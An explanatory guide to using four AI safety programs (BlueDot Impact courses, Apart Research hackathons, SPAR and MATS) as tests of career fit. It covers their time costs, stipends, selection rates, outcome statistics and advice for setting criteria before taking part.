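# Short AI safety programs as tests of career fit: BlueDot courses, Apart hackathons, SPAR and MATS

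## What a fit test is and what the four programs ask

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its jobs include running experiments on language models, analyzing regulation and managing the organizations that do both. Many people come to it from other careers, and several organizations run short programs in which newcomers can learn the subject or try the work before committing to it. Four of these are BlueDot Impact's courses, Apart Research's weekend hackathons, the part-time research projects of SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) and the full-time fellowship of MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security). "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to follow human intentions.

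A participant can use any of the four programs as a fit test, a limited trial of the work that helps them decide whether to commit further to it. Fit means how well a person is likely to do in a kind of work and how willing they are to keep doing it. 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you* defines personal fit by performance alone, as how well someone can expect to do compared with the typical person in the field, if they work at it. Willingness belongs in the definition too because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a student can push through a subject they dislike and still get good grades, but that is hard to sustain for ten or twenty years.

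Most methods predict job performance badly, but trying the work is a better guide than introspection. 80,000 Hours reproduces the results of a 2022 reanalysis of studies on hiring tests. Structured interviews did best, with a correlation of 0.42 with job performance. Work samples, in which a candidate does a short piece of the job, reached 0.33. Unstructured interviews, the method closest to gut feeling, reached 0.19, and years of experience only 0.07. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance that a test accounts for. For work samples this is about 11%, so a single trial leaves most of the variation unexplained. A newcomer may learn somewhat more from a trial than 11% suggests, since the studies covered people who had already applied for the job and had partly sorted themselves by fit.

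### Three questions about fit

Career fit can be split into three questions: whether someone wants to do the work, whether they can do it, and whether others will trust them to do it. Someone may enjoy the subject but not want the job, because much of a research job is debugging code and rewriting drafts. Someone who enjoys research may still be bad at it, for example because they keep choosing experiments that cannot answer their question. A capable researcher with no work to show may still get no offers.

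Employers have given some direct evidence on trust. In *Survey results* (2025), 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of AI safety organizations about hiring and how people can build the skills to get hired. Among the programs that several leaders recommended, BlueDot courses came first and MATS came third. Several respondents thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough AI background to people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience, though not for technical research roles. They also urged applicants to publish their work, because employers need to see that a candidate can do the work. What a participant can show employers after a program therefore matters for the third question, even if it adds little to what they have learned about themselves.

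### Signal, counterfactual and selection effect

A signal is evidence about fit, either for the participant or for an employer or later program. Apart Research reports that Sami Jawhar joined the technical staff of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, largely because of a hackathon project. The project was a signal to METR. Whether Jawhar enjoyed the hackathon would also be a signal, but only to Jawhar.

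The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the program. Luke Marks, who went through Apart's longer fellowship and later became a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic, put its benefit at "1.5–2 years of counterfactual career progress", meaning that the same career would have taken that much longer without the fellowship. This is an estimate, because nobody can observe the slower career.

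A selection effect is a good outcome that arises because a program admitted people who were already likely to succeed. MATS made offers to about 120 of its roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, according to its *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. MATS also reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. Suppose the same share of the 120, or 90 people, end up in such jobs, and 60 of them would have found one anyway. MATS would then have changed the outcome for 30 people, and the other 60 would be a selection effect. The 60 is invented for this example, and the real number is unknown.

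### The four programs compared

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that has taught free online courses since 2022. Groups of about eight people read the same material and discuss it with an expert. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* course is the closest to research and covers the main safety techniques and open problems.

Apart Research holds 48-hour weekend hackathons in which participants carry out a small research project. It uses these events to find talent and invites the most promising people into longer programs.

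SPAR matches each participant, called a mentee, with a mentor's research project for three months of part-time remote work. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for the latest round and expected to accept well over 500 mentees (Kairos, 2026).

MATS is the only one of the four that normally requires people to stop their other work. Its participants, called fellows, do research in Berkeley or London under a mentor. The latest cohort, Autumn 2026, ended on December 4.

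The table includes the next MATS cohort as well, because both the length and the stipend changed.

| | BlueDot Impact technical course | Apart Research hackathon | SPAR project | MATS fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 days or 6 weeks | One weekend | 3 months | Autumn 2026: 10 weeks. Winter 2027: 12 weeks |
| Total hours | 30 | Whatever the team works within 48 hours | About 65 to 260, at 5 to 20 a week | Autumn: 400. Winter: 480 |
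| Place | Online | Online, with local sites for some events | Online | Berkeley or London; remote case by case |
| Pay or price | Free | No pay; prizes at some events | No pay | Autumn: $5,000 a month. Winter: $6,400 a month. Both add housing, travel and meals |
| Prerequisites | Basic grasp of how language model training works | No research record | Relevant technical or policy background; some projects need specific skills | Age 18 or over; no AI safety experience, but several rounds of selection |
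| Produced by the end | Written exercises and a certificate | A short research report | A final report, often a paper or preprint | A research plan, a project and a symposium talk |

MATS offered $5,000 a month for the autumn cohort, or roughly $11,500 over ten weeks. It raised this to $6,400 a month for the winter cohort, which runs from January 19 to April 10, 2027. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* gives the same rate as $1,600 a week, or $19,200 for the full twelve weeks. The total is the same for the summer 2027 cohort, for which applications open on December 17.

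*Mentor*, a 2025 listing for SPAR mentors, describes SPAR as a volunteer program with a mandatory midterm report and final report. Most projects also lead to a paper or preprint with mentees as co-authors, according to SPAR's *Research program for AI risks*.

Hackathons do admit beginners in practice. In *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon*, the local organizer writes that 33 people came on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report, though most had never done AI safety research.

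### What the programs cost an engineer with ten spare hours a week

A software engineer with a full-time job and ten free hours a week could take BlueDot's 30-hour technical course over six weeks, using half of that free time. The six-day version takes five hours a day and would probably mean taking some leave. BlueDot Impact also strongly recommends first taking its 25-hour AGI Strategy course, which covers the wider debate about advanced AI. Taking both would require 55 hours over eleven weeks.

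A hackathon takes one weekend, so the engineer doesn't need to take leave. If the team works twelve hours each day, the engineer puts in 24 hours, which is more than two weeks' worth of spare time.

At ten hours a week, a SPAR project takes about 130 hours over thirteen weeks. The engineer can keep the job but has no free time for anything else until the project ends. Some projects need twenty hours a week, so the engineer has to find one that needs only ten.

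A ten-week MATS cohort takes 400 hours, which is forty weeks of the engineer's spare time. Fitting those hours into ten weeks would require taking leave or resigning. The winter cohort takes 480 hours over twelve weeks. MATS sometimes lets exceptionally strong candidates with other duties take part at 20 hours a week for a proportionally smaller stipend, but that is still twice the engineer's free time. On a $150,000 salary, twelve weeks of unpaid leave costs about $34,600 in lost pay. The $19,200 stipend reduces that loss to about $15,400 before tax, and free housing and weekday meals reduce it further. For many people, the greater risk will be that their employer refuses the leave.

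Applying to MATS takes much less time than attending. MATS advises setting aside a few hours for the first stage, and applicants for empirical research who advance take a coding assessment of three to five hours. Winter offers went out in early to mid-November for a January start, so successful applicants had about two months to arrange leave.

Together, the technical course, one hackathon and one SPAR project take about 184 hours, less than half the time the shorter MATS cohort requires. An engineer who finds out during those hours that research doesn't suit them has given up some evenings and a weekend, far less than one who finds out in the fourth week of MATS.

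### Setting up a test

The first step in testing fit is to identify what you are uncertain about. 80,000 Hours suggests ranking your career options and then asking what information would most change the ranking. No program can settle a question as broad as "Am I suited to AI safety?", but one can settle narrower questions, such as "Will I still want to read about alignment once the reading becomes technical?" or "Can I turn a vague idea into an experiment and finish it?"

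The next step is to pick the program that takes the least time and still helps resolve that uncertainty. Six weeks of technical reading helps show whether the interest lasts. A hackathon helps show whether a person can finish a small experiment, but not whether they would still care about the project in its third month. The engineer needs something like SPAR to find that out. Only MATS comes close to showing what full-time research is like.

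People can resolve some uncertainties without any of the four programs. 80,000 Hours describes a "ladder" of tests that begins with two to five hours of reading and a two-hour conversation with someone in the field, and ends with commitments of 2 to 24 months. An engineer who wants to know what a typical working day is like, or whether the salary would cover a mortgage, should start with the conversation.

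The last step, taken before the program starts, is to write down which results would lead the participant to continue, change direction or stop. Without such a criterion, the participant can read almost any outcome as encouragement, particularly after spending months in the field and making friends there. A discouraged participant can make the opposite mistake and conclude from one bad weekend that they are unsuited to the work.

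For the technical course, the engineer might write:

- Continue to a hackathon if, by the fifth week, I have read two papers that nobody assigned.
- Change direction, and try BlueDot's governance course, if the policy discussions hold my attention and the technical readings do not.
- Stop if I skip the reading in two of the six weeks for no better reason than reluctance.

The engineer can observe each of these directly. Winning a prize or a place in the next program is a worse criterion because it depends partly on who else entered.

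The bar for stopping should also depend on how much the test can show. A weekend experiment may fail because the team chose a bad dataset, so one failure is weak evidence about ability. Reluctance that lasts six weeks is better evidence about willingness. 80,000 Hours also suggests ending the tests when the best guess no longer changes or when the time set aside for the decision runs out. The engineer might allow 200 hours before deciding whether to ask for leave, which is slightly more than the course, the hackathon and the SPAR project require.

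### Taking the programs in order, or not

The four programs form a sequence from the least time to the most, and their organizers partly treat them that way. BlueDot Impact presents its technical course as preparation for fellowships, including SPAR and MATS. But none of the four requires applicants to have completed another. SPAR accepts people with no research experience, and many of its successful mentees had none.

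Fellows seem to follow the sequence only loosely. *Where do AI Safety fellows go* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine AI safety fellowships, including MATS and Apart's. Only 12.4% of them had done another fellowship beforehand. For MATS the share was 15.1%, or 33 of 218 people, and 13 people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, in either direction. These counts are probably too low. The author estimates that the profiles cover a third to a half of all alumni, and people are less likely to list a junior program on LinkedIn than a prestigious one. The figures also don't show how many fellows first took an introductory course.

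Skipping a step makes sense when the participant already knows what they would learn from it. A machine learning researcher who has published for years has little to learn from a hackathon about finishing an experiment, and may do better to apply to MATS directly. Other people apply to the same program, or take part in it, more than once. About 26% of applicants to the summer 2026 MATS cohort had applied before, according to MATS, and a commenter on *Where do AI Safety fellows go* found that an average of about 10% of each MATS cohort had already been through the program.

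## Courses and hackathons: testing interest and first attempts at research

In April 2026, BlueDot Impact reported rejecting more than half of applications to its AGI Strategy course and about 75% of those to Frontier AI Governance, a course on how governments and others should control the most capable AI systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the mental work people can do.) BlueDot considers most of the rejected governance applicants reasonable candidates who picked the wrong course. It does not offer training in corporate compliance or the fairness of hiring algorithms.

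BlueDot looks for applicants who have already acted on their interest, for example by going to events, writing, building something or applying for jobs. It has rejected people from prestigious institutions who wrote three-word applications. It also wants a plan more specific than "apply for fellowships", which appears in dozens of applications every round. Governance applicants have to name a gap in their knowledge that the course would fill, and finishing AGI Strategy doesn't guarantee them a place.

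The later careers of BlueDot's graduates partly reflect these selection criteria, since someone already applying for AI safety jobs is more likely than most people to get one.

### What happens in a course

Each unit of the technical course begins with two to three hours of reading and writing. The group then discusses the material with its facilitator on a two-hour video call. Topics include training methods that use human feedback, tests for dangerous behavior, and "AI control", which means limiting the harm a model could do even if its goals were bad.

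Chris Strahle, who has facilitated biosecurity groups for BlueDot Impact, described in August 2026 how such a discussion works. Participants put their questions into a shared document beforehand and divide up the exercises so that each person can explain a different one. Strahle expects them to have read the main texts and spent 15 to 30 minutes on the exercises, and asks anyone unprepared to move to another session. Strahle used to let unprepared people listen in silence, but they often came unprepared the next time too. A participant using the course to test fit should therefore record any missed preparation and the reason for it.

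The course is a reasonable test of interest because the reading is repetitive and easy to put off. It also tests understanding, since participants have to explain the material to others who have read it. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer describes how the unit on mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its answers) led them to start a project on the subject. Because nobody had assigned the project, it is better evidence of interest than finishing the course.

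The same engineer says the discussions made the material easier to remember and the weekly meetings kept the reading on track through a busy few weeks. These are good reasons to take the course with a group, but they make it harder to judge a participant's own interest in the subject, because a lively group can help someone finish papers they would have abandoned alone and a dull one can put off someone who would have enjoyed the subject. One way to check is to see whether the participant is still reading a month after the last meeting.

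Finishing the course is much weaker evidence of research ability. Strahle writes a model answer to each exercise before the session for comparison with the participants' answers, but in research nobody has the answer in advance. Researchers also have to choose the question, decide what would count as an answer, and notice when an experiment has gone wrong. Participants get little practice at this from discussing other people's finished papers. Employers can conclude from the certificate only that someone completed the course.

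### Adding a project

BlueDot addresses this problem with a second program, the *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*. Participants spend 25 hours on their own small project, with a one-hour group check-in each week, and publish a write-up. They should already be comfortable coding, and graduates of the technical course get priority. Past participants have repeated published experiments, extended a paper, or repaired software that other researchers use. People who don't code can write an essay instead.

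Ivan Wiryadi's project from the January 2026 round, which BlueDot Impact named an outstanding submission, shows that a good research question can be small. Other researchers had trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to detect high-stakes conversations. Wiryadi translated the test conversations into Indonesian and ran the same probes on them. On one model the average score fell from 0.905 to 0.896, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell far more, by 6% to 13%, when the probes moved from artificial training conversations to realistic ones. Wiryadi concluded that this second drop was the more pressing problem for anyone who wanted to use the probes. The project shows a reader that Wiryadi chose a question that fitted the time, made a comparison that could answer it, and admitted that the effect of language was small.

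The project also gives employers work to evaluate. In *Should you do an AI safety research / engineering project?*, BlueDot Impact reports that hiring managers in government, nonprofits and AI companies call an excellent project one of the strongest hiring signals. It recommends a project as a "cheap test" for people who don't yet know how they want to contribute. It advises people who already have a strong portfolio to apply for jobs first, because candidates often underestimate how experienced they are.

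### What became of BlueDot's students

BlueDot has published a follow-up of its 2022 alignment course, for which it received 450 applications and made 342 offers. It judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 it surveyed the alumni and searched for them online, and counted 123 working on AI safety roughly full-time, an increase of 105.

Of the 105 participants who went on to work in AI safety, 85 had already written in their applications that they wanted to do so. BlueDot claims only that the course helped these 85 get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan. BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course, though it counts all 20 in its summary.

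The course cost about £150,000, or £440 a student. That is about £1,400 for each additional person working in AI safety, or about £7,500 for each of the 20 people whose change of career BlueDot credits to the course. The second figure is closer to what a funder would want to know, but it depends heavily on how many people would have stayed out of the field without the course. If only 10 of the 20 would have, the cost per person doubles to about £15,000. If the course was decisive for all 20, and also for 20 of the 85 who already wanted to enter the field, the cost per person falls to about £3,800.

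BlueDot had no comparison group to narrow this range. The field grew between 2022 and 2024, and ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew widespread attention to AI. Someone with no career plan in January 2022 might have found AI safety a year later without taking a course. BlueDot could have looked up the 108 applicants who got no offer, though it had judged them weaker, so the comparison would have been imperfect. The results are also a weak guide to the effect of a course taken today, because in 2022 BlueDot accepted 76% of applicants and often did not know who had attended or done the reading. It is now more selective and tracks attendance and reading.

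In mid-November 2026, BlueDot Impact still stated on its homepage that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", a figure that an audit has criticized. The figure is hard to reconcile with BlueDot's other numbers. Its *About us* page says it has trained more than 10,000 people, and a quarter of those would be 2,500. But in October 2026, when BlueDot introduced an interview with its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, it gave an estimate that two to three thousand people in total work full-time on making AI go well. On the page for its technical course, BlueDot puts the number of its own alumni doing such work only in the hundreds. In a 2025 job advertisement, it had counted around 1,000 graduates in "high-impact jobs", out of more than 5,000 people trained.

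Part of the gap may come from different definitions. "Graduates" may leave out people who dropped out, and "impactful roles" may include jobs in biosecurity or government. The 25% does not mean that an applicant has a one-in-four chance of getting a job in AI safety through the course.

### A weekend at a hackathon

In June 2026 Apart Research held a hackathon across Latin America, Africa and Asia-Pacific, with 17 local sites. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages on technical safety, security, responsible AI or governance. The organizers in Colombia and Mexico later wrote detailed accounts of how beginners coped.

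According to *Running the Bogotá hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety Hackathon* by Jose Gelves, 179 people applied for roughly 40 places at the Bogotá site. Gelves asked each applicant to name a problem they would like to work on and a first step they could take in a weekend, and found that the answers predicted the quality of the final reports better than credentials did. About 60 people got a place and 33 came. By Sunday 24 were still working, and 12 of them stayed until five in the morning to finish.

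The first task is to find a team. In Bogotá this went badly because Gelves had not published a list of who was coming or what they wanted to build. One strong participant left partly because they had no way to identify good collaborators. A newcomer can reduce this risk by arriving with an idea and looking for people who want to work on it.

Next the team needs a research question. AI Safety México, which ran sites in Mérida and Guadalajara, held a three-hour rehearsal on the first day and found that many participants expected to build a product, so mentors had to steer them towards research. A chatbot that warns users about scams may be useful, but the team has done research only if it measures something, such as how often the warnings are wrong. This difference matters for testing fit because software engineers who enjoy building the tool but resent the measuring have learned something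 about which jobs to look for.

Teams spend the rest of the weekend running the experiment and writing it up, often in a rush. They commonly have no working code on Sunday morning and still submit a good report by the deadline. Judges then score the reports. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2026 hackathon where a panel of more than 40 judges rated novelty, impact, rigor and clarity.

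Beginners can do well under these conditions. Two of the six winning projects across the three regions came from the Bogotá site, where 9 of the 13 attendees who answered a pre-event survey had at most taken a course or read about the field. In Mexico, 65 people with no research experience in AI safety produced 19 projects, one of which ranked in the top 20% of all submissions.

The enthusiasm participants report afterwards is harder to interpret. In Bogotá, 14 of the 16 people who answered Apart's survey said they were now trying to move into AI safety work. Gelves advises taking that number "with a pinch of salt". Only about half of attendees answered, and people who left early were probably less likely to. Gelves had also favored applicants who already knew something about AI safety, so some of the 14 may have been trying to enter the field before the weekend. Nine of the 16 said they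 were continuing their project or starting related work, which is better evidence because it describes what they were doing rather than what they hoped to do.

A strong teammate can make a hackathon result misleading. The Mexican teams had about three members each, and the finished report doesn't show who chose the question or noticed the error in the data. Someone who spent the weekend formatting references may win a prize and overestimate their own ability. The easiest remedy is for each member to write down on Monday which decisions were theirs. Another is to enter alone, as Andres Mosquera did in Bogotá with a winning project on which steps in a model's reasoning lead to socially biased answers.

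A weekend project can also make people look less able than they are, usually because the question was too big. Over a weekend in July 2026, a newcomer tried to build an automated test for secret loyalties, meaning a model's hidden tendency to serve a particular person or group. In *A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI*, the newcomer acknowledges that further research is needed to establish whether the test is reliable. Experienced researchers could spend months on that question, so leaving it open after two days doesn't indicate poor ability. A better measure of a beginner's attempt at a question this size is whether they noticed it was too big and narrowed it. Some failures have nothing to do with the team. In Bogotá, the internet was unreliable, participants paid for their own computing, and the last day fell on a national election.

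### The Studio, the Fellowship and Apart's totals

Apart Research says in *Fellowships* that it invites the top 5 to 20% of hackathon projects into the Studio, a program of about five weeks in which teams develop a research proposal. About 40% of Studio participants go on to the Fellowship, which lasts 12 to 24 weeks and aims at a published paper. At these rates, about 2 to 8 of every 100 hackathon projects would lead to the Fellowship. Both stages take at least ten hours a week, and neither normally pays a stipend.

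To enter the Studio, a team has about two weeks to turn its weekend report into a polished blog post. In its *Blogpost Studio Application*, Apart Research asks for less jargon, a comparison with the most similar earlier work, more samples and an analysis of uncertainty. It warns against adding new methods because teams are likely to take on too much. Rewriting the report tests whether participants are willing to keep working after the excitement of the hackathon is over, when most of the remaining work is checking and revision. Participants without an invitation can try it too. If they keep finding reasons not to reopen the report, it is useful to learn that before applying for three months of the same work.

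Most people will not get an invitation, and Apart Research intends this. It describes its programs as a funnel that narrows to a few projects, which lets its staff concentrate on those. By November 2025, Apart had counted more than 5,000 participants in 45 hackathons, 485 reports, 105 fellows and 30 people who later took jobs at AI safety organizations. Its Meetup page listed more than 6,000 participants in 55 events as of around January 2026.

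The ratio of 30 placements to 5,000 participants, 0.6%, does not measure the chance that a hackathon will lead to a job. Apart had more than ten participants for every report, while the teams in Mexico had about three members. Unless teams elsewhere were much larger, most of the 5,000 never submitted anything. Many others may not have wanted to change jobs, or may have attended too recently to have done so. The count of 30 is also probably too low, because Apart has kept little data on people who took part at local sites, and organizers in Paris and at Georgia Tech have told it of further career changes.

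Dividing by the 105 fellows instead gives 29%, but Apart had already picked the fellows for their research, and some of the 30 may have found jobs through a hackathon project without ever becoming fellows. To estimate a success rate, Apart would need to follow everyone who submitted a report and was looking for a job, including those it did not invite. Even then, Apart would not know how many of them would have found a job without the hackathon.

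### When AI writes the code

A finished project no longer reliably shows that its author can program. In *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* (2026), BlueDot Impact tells participants to let AI tools write all of their code. It argues that a sprint of about 30 hours is too short to learn both engineering and research, and that participants should spend the time on "research taste", by which it means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing, and changing one's mind when the results are surprising.

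This is mostly good advice for someone testing their fit for research. If an AI tool can set up an experiment in minutes, a participant can complete several rounds of choosing an experiment and interpreting the results in a weekend, instead of perhaps one. The outcome also depends less on whether the participant already knew the right software library. Someone who wants an engineering job needs a separate test of engineering, such as a timed coding assessment or a few days of debugging unfamiliar code.

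The risk is that the participant doesn't know what the code does. BlueDot recommends asking the same model to summarize the code, then questioning it until the participant is confident. This helps, but if the code is based on a misreading of the request, the summary may be too. A stronger check is to run the experiment on a case where the answer is known. In a project like Wiryadi's, the participant could randomly shuffle the labels that mark which conversations are high-stakes. The score should then fall to about 0.5, and if it stays at 0.9, the code has a mistake.

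AI tools can suggest the question and draft the report too, so even a well-chosen experiment is weaker evidence about its author than it was a few years ago. People still stand out if they can defend the work in conversation by explaining why they chose this comparison, which result would have changed their conclusion, and where the method fails. Daniel Hernández, a mentor at the Guadalajara site of AI Safety México, saw beginners explain in their final presentations, after a single weekend, where their solution broke and what they had assumed.

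Some selectors already ask for this kind of evidence. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda set his 2025 MATS applicants a research task of about 12 hours, advised them on using language models for it, and asked them to explain what they had learned about the problem. Participants can set themselves a similar test by closing the AI tool and explaining the project to a friend for ten minutes. This will be easier if, during the weekend, they logged which decisions they made themselves and which suggestions they accepted without being able to say why.

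## SPAR and MATS: testing research under a mentor

A weekend project usually ends with its first results. Over three months, a researcher also gets results that are bad or make no sense, and has to explain them to a mentor every week. A mentored project therefore tests whether someone keeps working after an idea fails and whether criticism changes what they do. The mentor sees this happen and can describe it to an employer.

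Choosing the next experiment is the hardest skill to test in a weekend. Suppose a mentee trains a probe like the ones in Wiryadi's project and it scores 0.55, barely better than guessing. The labels may be wrong, the probe may be too simple, or the model may not represent the distinction at all. Checking fifty labels by hand takes an hour, while repeating the experiment on a larger model might take a week. A mentee who starts with the labels has chosen well, even if the labels turn out to be correct. Over three months, a mentor sees a dozen such choices, enough to judge whether the mentee consistently chooses well or just got lucky.

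In a January post, MATS (2026) says that fellows who do well tend to be comfortable with open-ended problems and willing to abandon their first ideas. It advises people who want clear assignments or well-defined answers to think twice about applying.

As in a course, weekly meetings push people to keep going, so a mentored project is weaker evidence of whether someone would persist alone. This matters mainly for people planning to do independent research on grants, since most jobs come with colleagues and deadlines.

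### Getting a SPAR project

SPAR applicants fill in a general form and then apply to specific projects. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Each mentor writes the application questions for their own project and decides whom to accept, if anyone.

In fall 2025, SPAR's most popular project drew 249 applications and its least popular drew five, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. Of the people who applied to one or two projects, 13% got a place, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. If each application succeeded independently, its chance of success would be about 9% for the first group and 5% for the other two. A sixth application therefore seems to help about as much as a third, though people who apply widely may also have broader skills.

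In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), a mentee describes applying to five projects in that round. The written answers took eight hours, and two mentors then each interviewed the applicant for half an hour about the project and those answers. The applicant later received an email rejecting them from all five projects. Both interviewers were surprised and got in touch to ask what had happened. The rejection was due to a misunderstanding about how selection worked and had nothing to do with fit. After speaking to Kairos, which runs SPAR, the applicant was able to take part.

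That mentee put the acceptance rate at around 18%, and it has since fallen. Kairos reported in 2026 that applications had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. It expected to accept well over 500 people, or somewhat more than one applicant in twelve. A strong applicant's chances have probably fallen less than the overall rate, because Kairos thinks the number of good applications has grown more slowly than the total.

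An unsuccessful application can still lead to research. In *Honest take on AI safety programs*, an applicant rejected by a SPAR mentor describes continuing with an idea from the mentor's work task, a test of persistence that led to a paper at a workshop of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

### Three months of part-time research

SPAR's organizers have long seen the program as a way to test career fit. SPAR (2023) gave testing fit as one reason for encouraging university students to do AI safety research.

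On its 2025 website, SPAR told mentors to meet the whole team weekly and each mentee every week or two. Between meetings, mentees run experiments or read and write drafts, and they submit regular written reports. SPAR asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week, so a mentor who spends two hours a week on four mentees has half an hour for each. Some mentors are fairly new to research, since the usual minimum is the experience of a late-stage PhD student or a MATS fellow. Kairos plans to hire research managers to support the less experienced mentors.

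The program ends with Demo Day, an online conference where mentees present posters and give short talks. SPAR (2025) announced more than 45 projects and a career fair that included METR and MATS for the May 2025 event. Presenting to strangers tests whether mentees understand their project well enough to defend it without their mentor's help.

Many mentors and mentees keep working together after the three months, and some mentors hire their mentees. An invitation to continue is a better sign of fit than a Demo Day prize, because the mentor has seen how the mentee works and is offering more of their time.

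SPAR publishes favorable testimonials from its mentees. One mentee, Noah, praises a mentor who was "in the trenches with us from the beginning". Another, Greta, received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and says the experience strengthened her passion for the work. SPAR chose these accounts, so they show what a good project is like but not how often mentees get one.

### The 80 people Kairos found in jobs

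Kairos went through its records for all past programs, used an AI agent to search for participants who now work full-time in AI safety, and checked each result by hand. It found about 80 in full-time roles at what it considers core AI safety organizations.

The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programs, including Pathfinder, which supports organizers of university groups. Kairos does not say how many were SPAR mentees or how many people it searched for, so the figure is not a placement rate for SPAR. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, an audit of 17 programs, says Kairos looked at around 80 people, but 80 is the number Kairos found in jobs.

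Kairos calls its count conservative, which is plausible because checking by hand removes people the agent included by mistake but doesn't recover anyone it missed. Kairos also credits its programs with a large fraction of these careers, partly because many of the 80 hadn't taken part in another organization's AI safety programs. It's therefore unlikely that another program led to those people's careers, but some of them might have found a job without any program.

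### Getting a MATS mentor

MATS has seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, policy and biosecurity. Each track is divided into streams, in which one or more mentors supervise work on a shared research agenda. Applicants who pass the early assessments apply to particular streams. Mentors and applicants then rank each other, and MATS uses the rankings to match them.

*My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026) describes the process from the applicant's side. The author had published research in mathematics but had no machine learning experience on their résumé. They spent 20 to 25 hours answering 14 questions for nine streams, most often about a research direction they wanted to pursue. Eight streams turned them down. The ninth, run by OpenAI's safety team, invited them to a 25-minute interview, in which they presented a paper they had received the day before, then discussed their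 own research interests.

The applicant had spent a lot of time reading the interviewer's earlier papers, but they never came up. The interviewer asked about the applicant's written answer, which the applicant hadn't reviewed. The SPAR mentee made the same mistake with another fellowship, Astra, when a Google DeepMind researcher asked about a proposal the mentee hadn't thought about for some time. Both got offers anyway. These interviewers seem to have cared more about whether applicants could think through their own ideas than whether they knew the interviewers' publications. The successful answer to OpenAI had named the models to test and explained how intermediate results would change the plan.

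### The work at MATS

Fellows learn different things about fit depending on their stream. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream set the direction and left the tactics to fellows. In another stream, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and other organizations pitched projects, and fellows had about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Arthur Conmy, who ran a stream on interpretability techniques, finds it easier to steer a project than to teach speed, and so wanted people who could execute quickly. A fellow whose mentor chooses the question learns much more about their ability to carry out research than about their ability to direct it.

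Most fellows also meet a research manager every week. MATS introduced this role partly because fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will later evaluate them. In its review of the winter 2023–24 program, MATS (2024) describes an early trial in which the manager asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, and whether the fellow had any feedback for the mentor. The manager then sent the mentor a weekly summary, so fellows may want to ask what their manager will pass on. The median fellow that winter estimated that research management had helped them accomplish 10% more.

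Fellows traditionally write a research plan midway through and present their work at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides based on the mentor's endorsement and a review of the plan and presentation by people who don't know whose work it is. In recent cohorts, about 80% of fellows who applied got an extension, so getting one is weak evidence of how a fellow compares with the others. A refusal is stronger evidence, but it may reflect a project that went badly.

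### The 2024 survey of MATS alumni

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, the last of which ran in summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the respondents, 78% were doing alignment work. This included 49% who were working or interning on AI alignment or control and 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The independent researchers had not necessarily convinced any employer to hire them.

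The response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 reported doing alignment work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't answer were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were. People who had left the field were probably less likely to answer, so the true share may well have been below 78%.

The result also depends on what counts as working in AI safety. Among fellows who did the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% were working full-time on AI safety within five months and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. Including the second group raises the figure to 83%.

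The survey describes a much smaller program than today's. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd replied to the audit that an updated analysis was in progress. MATS also surveyed alumni in 2025, but *Where do MATS alumni go* warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

### What a mentor's reference adds

A paper shows what a team produced, but a mentor can also tell an employer who noticed a mistake in the data, how much help the candidate needed, and what they did when nothing worked for a month. The mentor's account is especially useful for team projects and for work that relied heavily on AI tools.

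In winter 2023–24, MATS mentors formally evaluated 56 fellows. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, but only 41% could get an offer from an AI company's safety team. So at least a third of the fellows seemed able to do publishable research but not to get such a job. These were predictions, and the mentors had reason to be generous about people they had chosen themselves.

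A mentor's reference is also based on less evidence than the mentor's title suggests. A mentor who meets a fellow for an hour a week talks with them for twelve hours over a twelve-week program. Participants can give the mentor more evidence by keeping a short log of what they tried, including the failures, and sending it before each meeting.

### When the mentor or project is a poor match

Jay Bailey, a software engineer who attended MATS in early 2023, describes a poor match in *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*. Bailey had applied to mentors who seemed likely to say yes, and was not very excited about the work that followed. The projects weren't ready when the fellows arrived, so Bailey and another fellow ran a quick experiment on deception in a language model while they waited. Their mentor asked them not to publish it, and Bailey became less willing to start things independently.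 Bailey also spent time trying to improve at mathematics instead of using existing engineering skills, and got little done.

Bailey's output alone would have suggested poor fit, but Bailey came to believe that situations cause low productivity more often than people think. The situation didn't explain everything, though. Bailey next tried mechanistic interpretability, found the daily work a chore, and struggled to see what to do after the obvious first steps. On the same project, however, Bailey did well at engineering tasks that sped up a collaborator's research. A UK government task force on AI safety later hired Bailey to work on evaluations, where these difficulties disappeared.

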